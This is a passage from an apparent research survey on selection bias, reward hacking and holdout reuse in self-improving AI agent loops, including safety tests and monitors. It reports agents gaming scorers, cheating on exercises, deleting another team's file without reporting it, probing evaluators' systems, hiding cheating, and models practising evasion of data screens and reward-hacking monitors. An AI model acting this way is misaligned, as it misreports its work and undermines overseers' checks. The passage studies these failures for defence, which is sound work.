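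The revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), used an updated loop on 200 of the operations. The average speed-up was 3.13 times with all the tasks and 1.49 times without those that had exploitable faults, so most of the apparent gain was false, but a useful speed-up remained. Some of the cheating kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster than PyTorch. The paper also introduced a benchmark that checks each kernel with several kinds of input.

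### Why selection finds flaws without any intention

A loop can find flaws in its tests even if nothing in it is trying to cheat. It only needs some variety among the candidates and a rule that keeps the highest score. Early program repair tools edited code by fixed procedures, with no language model, and still produced patches that exploited weak tests.

Suppose one candidate in 200 happens to exploit a flaw in the tests. A developer who tries 20 versions has about a 10 percent chance of finding one that does. A loop that tests 200 has a 63 percent chance, and one that tests 700 has a 97 percent chance. Once found, the exploit will probably get the top score by a wide margin, because a kernel that does the task might be one and a half times as fast as PyTorch, while a kernel that does no work can appear to be a hundred times as fast.

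The winner becomes the parent of the next candidates, which inherit the exploit along with the rest of its code. In Sakana's design, the fastest kernels could also serve as examples for other operations, so an exploit could spread to those too. A candidate that scored well by luck will usually score lower when retested, but an exploit keeps earning the same high score, which a real improvement can't match.

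*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured how reward hacking, or test gaming, grows during a search. Agents improved code against a public set of tests, and the researchers checked the results on a separate set. The share of cases that gained only on the public tests rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. The paper counts all of these cases as reward hacking, but such gains can also come from luck or from code that fits the public tests too narrowly, so the figures are best read as an upper limit on gaming.

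Keeping an archive gives some protection, because versions that don't cheat remain available as parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that on SWE-bench, a set of ordinary coding tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50.0 percent with its usual mix of parents, compared with 39.7 percent when it always built on the top scorer. Its usual rule also never picks an agent with a perfect score as a parent. The rule can still pick an agent that cheats on only some tasks, and the agent's high score makes that more likely.

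### How often current agents cheat

An agent may also cheat while it works on a task, even if its harness contains no exploit. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

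| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. The rates depend on the scenarios and may be quite different in a loop that edits harnesses. But if 0.8 percent applied to a search that ran 60 harnesses on 89 tasks each, about 43 of the 5,340 attempts would involve cheating.

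Cheating can raise a score substantially. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, where the goal is to find a hidden string of characters. The models passed 41.5 percent of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer in the test system's files.

The strictest instructions not to cheat lowered the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more than before. In a self-improving loop, such an instruction would be part of the harness, so a proposer could delete it, and the loop might keep the deletion because the pass rate went up.

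### Keeping the verifier out of reach

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and the kernel exploit, the candidate's code controlled something the verifier relied on. A safer verifier would run separately, on files the candidate can't change. It would get its record of tool calls from the program that carries them out instead of from the agent's log, and it would clear the memory before running a kernel.

Separating the verifier from the agent protects it from tampering but doesn't improve its tests. The patches that mishandled Django passwords never touched the verifier. Separation can also fail if an agent finds a way through it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking task that a setup error had made impossible. The model tried to reach the institute's test systems by running code on an outside service, and set off a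 security alert. The attempt failed because those systems were well protected, but it shows how a faulty task can lead an agent to attack the verifier.

### A second set of tests

A different verifier can catch errors the original misses. Suppose that 20 of every 100 passing patches are wrong, roughly the rate Yu and colleagues found. If a second set of tests catches three-quarters of the wrong patches and rejects no correct ones, 5 of the remaining 85 patches would be wrong, or about 6 percent.

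The second set of tests helps only if its gaps differ from those in the first. If the same model writes both sets from the same description, it may overlook the same requirement twice. If the loop uses the second set to choose every candidate, the search can start to exploit that set's gaps too. The second set is more useful as an occasional check on versions already selected using the first set.

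A sudden jump in the score is a good reason to check whether the system did the task. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested a less demanding check, in which the agent reviewed its own work at random or after a large jump. This reduced the share of false gains on kernels by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On a second benchmark it made no consistent difference, and in some settings it made the problem worse.

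### Reading the winning change

Someone can also read the winner's code before the loop builds on it. The edit that removed the markers was short, and a reviewer who knew what the markers were for could have rejected it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applied this kind of review to Sakana's published kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel listed as correct and had it reviewed. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest. Reviewing at the end makes the final result more accurate, but it can't recover the test runs that the loop used to improve a cheat.

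Automated reviewers reduce the work of checking for gaming, but they make more mistakes. Lange, Sun and colleagues trained models to spot three kinds of ordinary error in kernels, and the models were right 73 to 82 percent of the time. If a reviewer for gaming were right 80 percent of the time and 5 of every 100 winners had gamed the tests, it would catch 4 of those 5 but also wrongly reject 19 of the other 95, and people would still have to sort through all 23.

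Reviewers have to read transcripts as well as code edits, because an edit that looks harmless can lead a model to cheat during a run. For example, an instruction to keep working until every test passes might lead a model to tamper with a test it can't pass honestly. Reviewers also can't rely on the model's own account. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they didn't consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning either. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts behind its published results, but it expects this to become less effective as models get better at hiding what they do.

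## How should tests be split, hidden and renewed?

A score on held-out tasks is trustworthy only if those tasks have not influenced the system. Suppose a team runs a loop, tests the winner on 100 held-out tasks, finds little gain, changes the proposer's instructions and runs the loop again. If the team does this ten times and reports the best held-out score, it has used the held-out tasks to choose among ten loops. The winner's curse then applies to the reported score, even if nobody looked at the tasks.

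### When each question depends on the last answer

The harm is small if all the candidates exist before anyone sees a result. When someone scores k such candidates on n randomly drawn tasks, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n).

If 60 candidates are scored on a test of 10,000 tasks, there is a 95 percent chance that every score will be within 2.0 points of its true value. With 6,000 candidates, that margin grows to only 2.5 points. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that test sets in machine learning usually have at least 10,000 items, so reusing them in this way is little cause for concern. With 100 tasks, the margins are ten times as wide.

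The formula no longer holds if earlier scores influence later candidates, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much this can inflate a score. On a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, an attacker submits 500 random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50 percent, and combines them into a new sheet by majority vote on each question. The kept sheets agree with the secret answers slightly more often than chance on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined sheet should score about 58 percent, compared with about 52.4 percent for the best random sheet, but it would still score about 50 percent on new questions.

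With exact scores, the error from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, so a test offers little protection once k approaches n. On a test of 100 questions, 100 random answer sheets are enough to reach about 71 percent. A development loop that combines many edits, each accepted for a small measured gain, can have a similar effect even if nobody intends an attack.

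Better ways of reporting results also have a limit. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² questions from n test tasks in the worst case, when each question may depend on earlier answers. For 100 tasks, that is on the order of 10,000 questions, and only a method that carefully restricts what each answer reveals could get near that number.

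### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' own method, Thresholdout, is for a developer who can see everything about the search set but can reach the held-out set only through a program:

1. The developer submits a candidate, and the program computes its average score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the search score, which the developer already knew.
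3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold so that the developer can't work out exactly where it is. With a threshold of 5 points, if a candidate scores 70 percent on the search set and 68 percent on the held-out set, the program reports 70. If the scores are 85 and 69, it reports a number near 69 and the budget shrinks. The developer learns very little about the held-out tasks unless a candidate has overfitted.

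In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out tasks, as long as the number of questions that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of the number of tasks. But the proof requires very large sets. For 100 questions, an overfitting budget of 10 and answers within 10 points of the truth with 95 percent probability, Dwork and colleagues' formula requires about 14 million tasks. For 100 candidates fixed in advance, about 415 tasks would give the same accuracy. The method may well work with far fewer tasks than the formula requires, but a team with a few hundred can't rely on the guarantee.

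The budget is still useful for small sets because it limits how often the held-out results can change the developer's mind. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an even stricter interface that returns only yes or no. Developers explore freely on other data and use the held-out set to confirm a result before publishing it.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where entrants can submit repeatedly. If a new score beats the last one shown by more than a fixed step, the Ladder shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score.

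Here is an example with 100 tasks and a step of 5 points:

| Submission | Actual score | Needed for a new score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | – | 60 |
| 2 | 64 | more than 65 | 60 |
| 3 | 66 | more than 65 | 65 |
| 4 | 69 | more than 70 | 65 |
| 5 | 72 | more than 70 | 70 |

The entrant can't tell that the second submission did better than the first, or that the fourth did better than the third. The majority-vote attack depends on small differences like these. Because the displayed score can rise only about 20 times between 0 and 100, the whole history of a competition reveals little about the secret answers.

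The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of tasks, so extra submissions do much less harm than when exact scores are reported. Small test sets are again a problem. With 60 submissions and a step of 5 points, the error by Blum and Hardt's formula is at most about 15 points for 10,000 tasks. For 100 tasks the limit is over 100 points, so the formula guarantees nothing.

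Choosing the step in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it from the data. A new submission must beat the best one so far by more than one standard error of the difference between them. In the earlier example of 60 passes against 64, with 16 discordant tasks, the standard error and the candidate's gain are both exactly 4 points, so the gain is not large enough and the leaderboard still shows 60. This rule is lenient, roughly equivalent to a test at the 15 percent significance level. A loop could use the acceptance tests described earlier to control which version it keeps, and the Ladder to control what the proposer can learn from the scores.

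When Blum and Hardt tried coarser reporting on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, the rankings hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten were between entries too close to separate statistically. Blum and Hardt also suggest why reusing a test set is often harmless in practice. A researcher who consults it only to see whether a new model is clearly better than the last one is, in effect, already following the Ladder's rule.

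### Years of reuse on Kaggle and ImageNet

The competition site Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, used for leaderboard scores, and a private part, used to choose the winner at the end. This split provides a natural experiment on overfitting, because entrants who overfit to the public part should score lower on the private part.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. The most popular competition scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores matched closely. Even among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gap was typically below 1 percentage point. Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps, but all five had unusual data. One had a public set of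 only 90 examples, two had private sets of 100 and 209, one took all its data from seven people, and one had not divided its data properly at random.

Another test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every classifier scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set than on the original, a drop that can look like severe overfitting.

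Accuracy probably fell because the new images were harder. Choosing only the easiest candidates for the new set brought accuracy almost back to the original level. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, but the ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, and the best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2, so the gap between them grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, showed the same pattern.

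Many researchers had expected heavy reuse to cause problems, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes these results as a surprise. Results for automated tuning are less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches over the settings of machine-learning models, such as learning rates, and found no overfitting to the validation data in about 60 percent of them. Overfitting was substantial for some flexible models when the search relied on a single validation set, but averaging over several splits largely removed it.

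### Why agent loops are more exposed

The reassuring results come mostly from large test sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, whereas Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. The standard error is 0.4 points for an accuracy of 80 percent on 10,000 images, but 8.3 points for a pass rate of 50 percent on 36 tasks, the size of one part of a divided Terminal-Bench. The Kaggle competitions with large gaps had the test sets closest in size to an agent benchmark. Similarly, the final scores of the instruction-rewriting loops described earlier were far more inflated with 16 selection tasks than with 256.

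Loops also get more information from the tests than Kaggle entrants do. An entrant gets one number per submission, and Kaggle limits how often each entrant can submit. Entrants also know that the private score will decide the prize, so they have a reason not to chase the public one. A proposer that reads transcripts can copy details of the tasks into the harness. Rounding the scores or adding noise to them doesn't prevent this, because the proposer gets most of its information from the transcripts. The only reliable protection is to let the proposer read transcripts from one set of tasks and to choose and measure versions on others.

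### HarnessOpt-Bench as a model protocol

Ursekar and colleagues built this separation into HarnessOpt-Bench, a benchmark that measures how well AI models improve harnesses. Its development tasks serve as the search set, its validation tasks as the selection set, and its test tasks as the held-out set. The tasks come from OfficeQA (questions about business documents), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection of documents), Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GAIA (multi-step questions for a general assistant).

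| | Development | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 49 | 98 | 99 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 33 | 66 | 66 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 17 | 36 | 36 |
| GAIA | 33 | 66 | 66 |
| What the proposer can see | Tasks, individual results and transcripts | Total score only | Nothing |

Each development set has about half as many tasks as the validation or test set. This split is sensible because a proposer can learn a lot from one transcript, but an accurate score requires many tasks.

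The proposer can request up to 100 evaluations on the development set and 100 on the validation set. Across all requests, the attempts on each set are capped at the number needed to run that set four times, which is 144 for the Terminal-Bench validation set. A typical run made only eight requests, but they were large enough to use 83 percent of the allowed attempts.

The environment enforces these rules, so they don't depend on the proposer following instructions. The proposer works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can edit the harness but can't change the tasks or results. The test tasks, the passwords for outside services and the program that enforces the budget are all outside the sandbox. Every call to a model passes through a gateway, which counts the call and blocks it if the model isn't on the approved list.

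A total score hides individual results only if it covers enough tasks. The protocol allows evaluations on part of the validation set, and the average over a single task is that task's result. A team that copies this design should therefore set a minimum number of validation tasks per request.

Even with these protections, the validation scores were too optimistic. Of 162 runs with a validation score, 115 (71 percent) had a test score worse than their best validation score. If the two sets were equally hard and selection had no effect, about half would have done worse on the test.

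Test scores may have been lower partly because the test tasks were harder than the validation tasks, so Ursekar and colleagues claim only that the best visible score is optimistic. All the runs on one benchmark used the same two sets, so a single split that put harder tasks in the test set could have lowered dozens of test scores. The final candidate also did not always have the best validation score. Running the starting harness on both sets would help separate these causes. If it also scored 5 points lower on the test set, a 5-point drop for the winner would not be evidence of overfitting.

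Access to transcripts mattered less here than one might expect. Proposers mostly relied on short summaries of individual results and asked for full transcripts in only 7 of 180 runs. Gains tended to be smaller in runs where proposers spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation output, but this is only a correlation, and proposers may read more when stuck. Lee and colleagues found a large benefit from full transcripts on text classification, so how much hiding them hurts results probably depends on the task.

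### Does a separate selection set help?

Ding and colleagues tested this directly with Meta-Harness. They added a validation set and showed the proposer only its total score. From each search, they kept the harness with the best search score and the one with the best validation score, then ran both on held-out tasks.

The harness chosen by validation did better in 10 of 16 settings and worse in 6. If the two methods of choosing were equally good, a result at least this favourable to validation would occur about 23 percent of the time. The average improvement was 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, 8.0 on the household tasks in ALFWorld and 0.8 on the LiveMath mathematics questions. On CREATE, the test of creative associations, the score fell slightly.

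In 14 of the 16 settings, the harness chosen by validation still gained less on held-out tests than the search had reported. LiveMath shows two reasons why a validation set may not help. It had only 18 validation questions, so each counted for 5.6 points. Those questions also contained the giveaway answer option described earlier, so exploiting it raised the validation score too.

The experiment still mildly supports using a separate selection set, since the average benefits were much larger than the average loss. But a separate set also leaves fewer tasks for the search or the final test, a drawback the experiment didn't measure.

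### Replacing a used set

Once a held-out result has changed a decision, the team needs new held-out tasks for its next unbiased measurement. The old ones can still serve as selection or search tasks. It is hard to write new tasks later that match the difficulty of the old ones. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set using the same source of photographs, the same labelling instructions and the same kind of workers, but models still scored more than 10 points lower on it. A team that compared a new harness on new tasks with an old harness on old tasks could easily mistake a difference in task difficulty for a worse harness. It should therefore also run the incumbent and the starting version on every new set.

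A better plan is to collect more tasks than the loop needs, divide them at random at the start, and keep several batches sealed. The batches then differ only by chance. Recht and colleagues would have preferred a set like this for ImageNet, but none existed. For agents, the difficulty is having enough tasks. Dividing the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified into five batches would leave 100 in each, too few to measure a gain of a few points.

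Small variations can also make a test set last longer. Ursekar and colleagues say their benchmark resists hacking but does not rule it out, because repeated feedback may still reward tricks that work only on one fixed test. They suggest varying the tasks, the behaviour of the tools and the verifier's code from run to run. This would remove the advantage of a harness that depends on the exact wording of an error message, but not of one that reads error messages properly.

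### Ways of reporting a result

Hiding tasks protects the measurement, but a team also has to choose what to measure. These four methods answer different questions:

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Audit set | How much better is this version than the starting one? | A few dozen to a few hundred unused tasks |
| Repeated splits (SIREN) | How good is the version a tuning process would deploy? | A fixed shortlist and a separate pool of tasks |
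| Measured null | How much gain would appear if nothing had changed? | Repeated tests of the unchanged system |
| Repeated runs in shuffled order | Would the loop succeed again? | Several complete runs of the loop |

Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions from their instruction-rewriting loops on an audit set of 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection tasks uses to score candidates over 20 rounds. The typical (root-mean-square) error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, and the upward bias disappeared. Correcting the reported gains using only the loop's own data instead left average errors between −8.5 and +5.8 points, depending on the model and task.

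An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains a loop might find. It comes mostly from the small number of tasks, so halving it would take about 256 tasks. An audit set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, like any other held-out set. If the team checks it every week and stops the loop when the score looks good, it is using the audit tasks to choose the version.

SIREN is the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. A team that tunes a system again next month will probably end up with a different prompt, so the score of this month's winner doesn't answer its question. It needs to know how well the process of tuning and then deploying the result works on new tasks. SIREN approaches this in four steps:

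1. When the tuning ends, the team freezes a shortlist of candidates.
2. It takes a separate pool of tasks and divides it at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Scores on the first part set a weight for each candidate, and the method takes the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second part.
4. It repeats this for many random divisions and averages the results.

The method also gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the choosing and the measuring, without rerunning the tuning. But the interval treats the shortlist as fixed, so it doesn't cover the possibility that another tuning run would have produced a worse one, which the team also wanted to know about.

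In SIREN's main experiments, a candidate's weight is proportional to exp(score), where scores run from 0 to 1. If two prompts score 60 and 70 percent, their weights are 0.475 and 0.525, and SIREN reports a weighted average of about 65 percent. That figure is right for a team that picks between the two almost at random, but too low for a team that deploys the better one. A setting can put nearly all the weight on the top candidate. However, the proofs cover always taking the highest score only if the team smooths the rule or the winner has a clear lead.

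In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied models that train on their own answers. To measure the null, the result of a test when nothing has changed, they ran an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same tests. With one answer per problem at temperature 0, the untrained model appeared to learn 6 of 200 mathematics problems and forget 9. Most such changes came from the way the server grouped requests. In a separate comparison, sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

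Taking many samples doesn't remove the problem if the measure depends on rare successes. A common measure counts problems that the original model never solved and the new one solved at least once. The untrained model failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 competition problems. In a second round of 128 attempts, it solved 7 of them, so by this measure an unchanged model seemed to gain new abilities on 28 percent of the problems. The counts of newly solved cases in the LawBench experiment described earlier could be inflated in the same way.

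All seven problems had exactly one success, so requiring two excluded them all. But across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the same untrained model, the stricter measure still reported new abilities on 5.8 percent of such problems, and on 13.6 percent in the worst comparison. A single comparison of the untrained model with itself can therefore be misleading too. Xu and colleagues instead pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model and ran a separate statistical test for each problem, correcting for the number of tests. This method reported no changes in evaluations of the untrained model that were not in the pool.

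A loop that edits harnesses can run a similar check by entering an exact copy of the current harness as a candidate. Any gain the copy shows is noise. A run in which every candidate is a copy would show how much apparent progress luck alone produces, although it would need as much testing as a real run.

None of these checks shows whether the loop would work a second time. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods in which an agent writes notes after each task and uses them on later ones. They ran each experiment from start to finish three times on web-browsing tasks. On 180 tasks on the software platform GitLab, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without notes and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank, one of the two methods. A chance event early in a run can affect which notes the agent writes, and those notes then affect every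 later task.

Across both methods and 12 task groups, the variation between runs was larger with notes than without in 17 of 24 cases. This is weaker evidence of a general increase than it appears, because three runs give only a rough estimate of variation and both methods were compared with the same runs without notes. Still, one run is clearly not enough. On the full WebArena benchmark, ReasoningBank raised the average pass rate by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

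The order of the tasks mattered more. WebArena's usual order runs roughly from easy to hard, which gives the agent early successes to learn from. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the pass rate by 4.5 points instead of raising it. Some of its notes recommended using a programming interface, although the agent could only use a browser. Adding clearer information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31 percent of the loss. Real users don't send requests in order of difficulty, so the shuffled result better predicts how such an agent would do in practice.

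## What happens when the tests measure safety?

A loop can also select on safety tests. While the verifier in a coding task checks for a result that should be there, such as a page count of three, a safety test looks for behaviour that should be absent, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging their work. A version passes if the test finds no such behaviour, which can happen because it is safe or because the test missed the problem.

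AI companies use automated behaviour tests to compare each new model with earlier ones. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises the main test that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. An investigator model plays the user and the surrounding software in about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and a judge model scores the tested model on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. Each tested model goes through 2,300 sessions.

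Anthropic uses its behaviour tests to rank its models in system cards, the reports it publishes with each model. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ranks the model roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all earlier Claude models. Results can also be mixed. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but gave slightly more discouraging or moralizing answers. Some such differences will be due to chance. With 30 independent measures, each tested at the 5 percent level, an unchanged model would show at least one apparent change about 79 percent of the time.

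Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a system is safe if the team also used the test to choose the version. A team that keeps changing the system until it passes gives unsafe versions many chances to pass, while an unsafe version that takes a new test once has only one.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose half of all candidates are unsafe, and a test catches 80 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 100 candidates, 10 of the 50 unsafe ones and 45 of the 50 safe ones pass. A candidate that passes therefore has a 10/55, or about 18 percent, chance of being unsafe.

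If a candidate fails, the team can discard it and independently draw another from the same pool until one passes. The risk is still 18 percent, because earlier failures don't affect the next draw. The team needs 1.8 draws on average.

The result is different if the team modifies the failed version and tests it again. Suppose each change leaves an unsafe version unsafe but gives it a new 20 percent chance of passing. Within five tries, 67 percent of unsafe versions will pass, along with nearly all the safe ones, so a version that passes has a 40 percent chance of being unsafe. The test is still as accurate on any single version, but the procedure now catches only 33 percent of unsafe versions. Changes that remove the fault would improve these odds.

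Most loops also build each new version on one that passed. Suppose a loop starts from a safe version and 5 percent of its edits introduce a safety fault. If the test misses a fifth of these, each round has a 1 percent chance of letting a fault in. If the same test keeps missing the fault afterwards, the system has a 63 percent chance of being unsafe after 100 rounds, even though every version the loop kept had passed.

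Training on the test can lower the catch rate more directly, by teaching the model to behave well only in the tested situations. The table shows how the risk grows as the catch rate falls, if the test still flags 10 percent of safe versions.

| Unsafe versions caught | Chance that a version that passes is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 80% | 18% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 10% | 50% |

In the last row, the test flags safe and unsafe versions equally often, so a pass is no evidence that a version is safe. Nobody knows these rates for a real model, because measuring them would require knowing which versions are unsafe.

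### The case for validating but not training

MacDermott (2025) uses a similar calculation in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* to argue that the two uses of a test differ in kind. In his example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the goals its developers intended. Nine in ten of these ideas produce a misaligned model, and the test correctly classifies 90 percent of aligned models and 90 percent of misaligned ones.

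If the developer trains a model with a random idea, discards the model if it fails, and tries another idea until a model passes, that model has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. Of 100 models, 10 would be aligned and 90 misaligned, and 9 from each group would pass.

The developer could instead penalise the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails has very similar weights to a misaligned model that passes. Training would then probably make a small change that hides the misalignment, and the chance that the model is aligned would stay at about 10 percent. He acknowledges that the 10 percent figure is a guess about how training behaves, whereas the 50 percent follows from the setup.

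He compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. Asking strangers in the street will mostly find real French speakers, but putting up a poster that announces the sentence and a large prize will mostly find people who looked up the translation.

MacDermott is replying to the view that, when a safety test finds a problem, the only options are to stop AI development or to train the problem away. A developer can also discard the model and try a different training method, which leaves the test usable.

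Passing a poor test is still weak evidence of alignment. If only 1 percent of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2 percent. MacDermott suggests that several decent tests could together match one very good test if they are independent. In the example with an 18 percent risk, passing a second, independent test with the same error rates would lower the risk to about 5 percent. If the second test had the same blind spots as the first, the risk would stay close to 18 percent.

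### Where selection starts to resemble training

MacDermott concedes that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than picking ideas at random, and usually aim for the highest score instead of a fixed pass mark. That makes overfitting possible, though he thinks it is much less of a problem in validation than in training.

The size of the difference depends on how much information the search gets about the test. Each keep-or-discard decision provides at most one bit, but the bits add up over a long search, and a proposer that reads the failed transcripts gets much more. The loop then fits the system to the test much as training would, but more slowly.

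Developers will probably also reuse what helped an earlier model pass a safety test, such as a certain mix of training data, so the next model is not an independent draw. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Mythos Preview, warns that frequent iteration against evaluations can have a similar effect to training on them, especially when developers can adjust many things.

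A reader of MacDermott's post raised the separate problem that the ideas on the list may succeed or fail together. Suppose a team's general approach is equally likely to be good, with 10 percent of its candidates unsafe, or bad, with 90 percent unsafe. Half of all candidates are still unsafe, and a first candidate that passes still has an 18 percent chance of being unsafe. But a team that keeps trying new candidates will eventually get a pass even if its approach is bad. Averaged over good and bad approaches, the candidate it ends up with is unsafe 35 percent of the time. If the first three candidates fail and the fourth passes, the risk is 64 percent, because three failures suggest that the approach is bad. MacDermott agrees that validation helps only when some ideas work and others don't.

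Others object that training on a safety measure can be the right choice. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a direct reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already include many measures related to alignment. It argues that some measures are better used in training and others kept out of it, since the ones kept out determine what the developer can still measure. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* adds that iterating or even training against a detector is more useful the more robust the detector is.

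Much of this disagreement depends on how easily a system can pass a test without becoming safer. A model that refuses too many harmless requests can hardly pass a broad test of them without improving. Training on a test for hidden goals is much riskier, because a model that hides its goals can pass by behaving well during the test.

### What practice does to a safety screen

Anthropic has measured how well a monitor that looks for reward hacking in training transcripts holds up against repeated attempts. In a set of realistic examples, the monitor caught about 90 percent often enough for the company to rate them a severe issue.

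The researchers then took examples that the monitor caught reliably and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. With one attempt per example, detection rates fell by 1 to 60 percent, but every example stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and feedback between rounds, about 40 percent of the examples fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train models against the monitor.

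*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) describes a related stress test, run at Anthropic, of a screen for training data. The researchers told Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let Claude practise getting the data past the screen. After enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the screen and still made the model misaligned. A screen may therefore fail when the source of the data has practised getting past it, even if it works on data from sources that aren't trying to.

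In both experiments, the researchers instructed a model to get past the check. The results show how much less effective a check can become when a model practises getting past it, but not how often this happens when people use a loop only to improve a system. Selection can still favour whatever gets past a check even when nobody intends it to, as with test gaming on ordinary tasks.

### Which safety tests guide development

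Anthropic divides its safety evidence in much the same way as HarnessOpt-Bench divides its tasks. The *Alignment Risk Update* describes three parts:

| Part | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the fix | New material, deliberately different from the tests | Changing the model |
| "Val set" | A simple, fixed test that recreates a known problem | Comparing possible fixes |
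| "Test set" | Monitoring during training, audits, and monitoring of real use | Finding new problems and checking the final model |

Developers may iterate against the fixed test but not against the monitoring and audits. For example, one model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. The team traced the refusals to certain features of writing style and corrected an imbalance between existing datasets. They did not train on any requests about AI safety research, so any improvement on those requests had to come from the model generalising.

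Anthropic handled a more serious problem in Mythos Preview similarly. In an internal trial, early versions sometimes took destructive shortcuts or gave themselves access they shouldn't have had. Anthropic built training tasks that penalised this behaviour, without checking them against any safety evaluation. The most worrying cases had come from employees' complex real work rather than the test suite, so a good result on the suite would not have shown that the problem was fixed.

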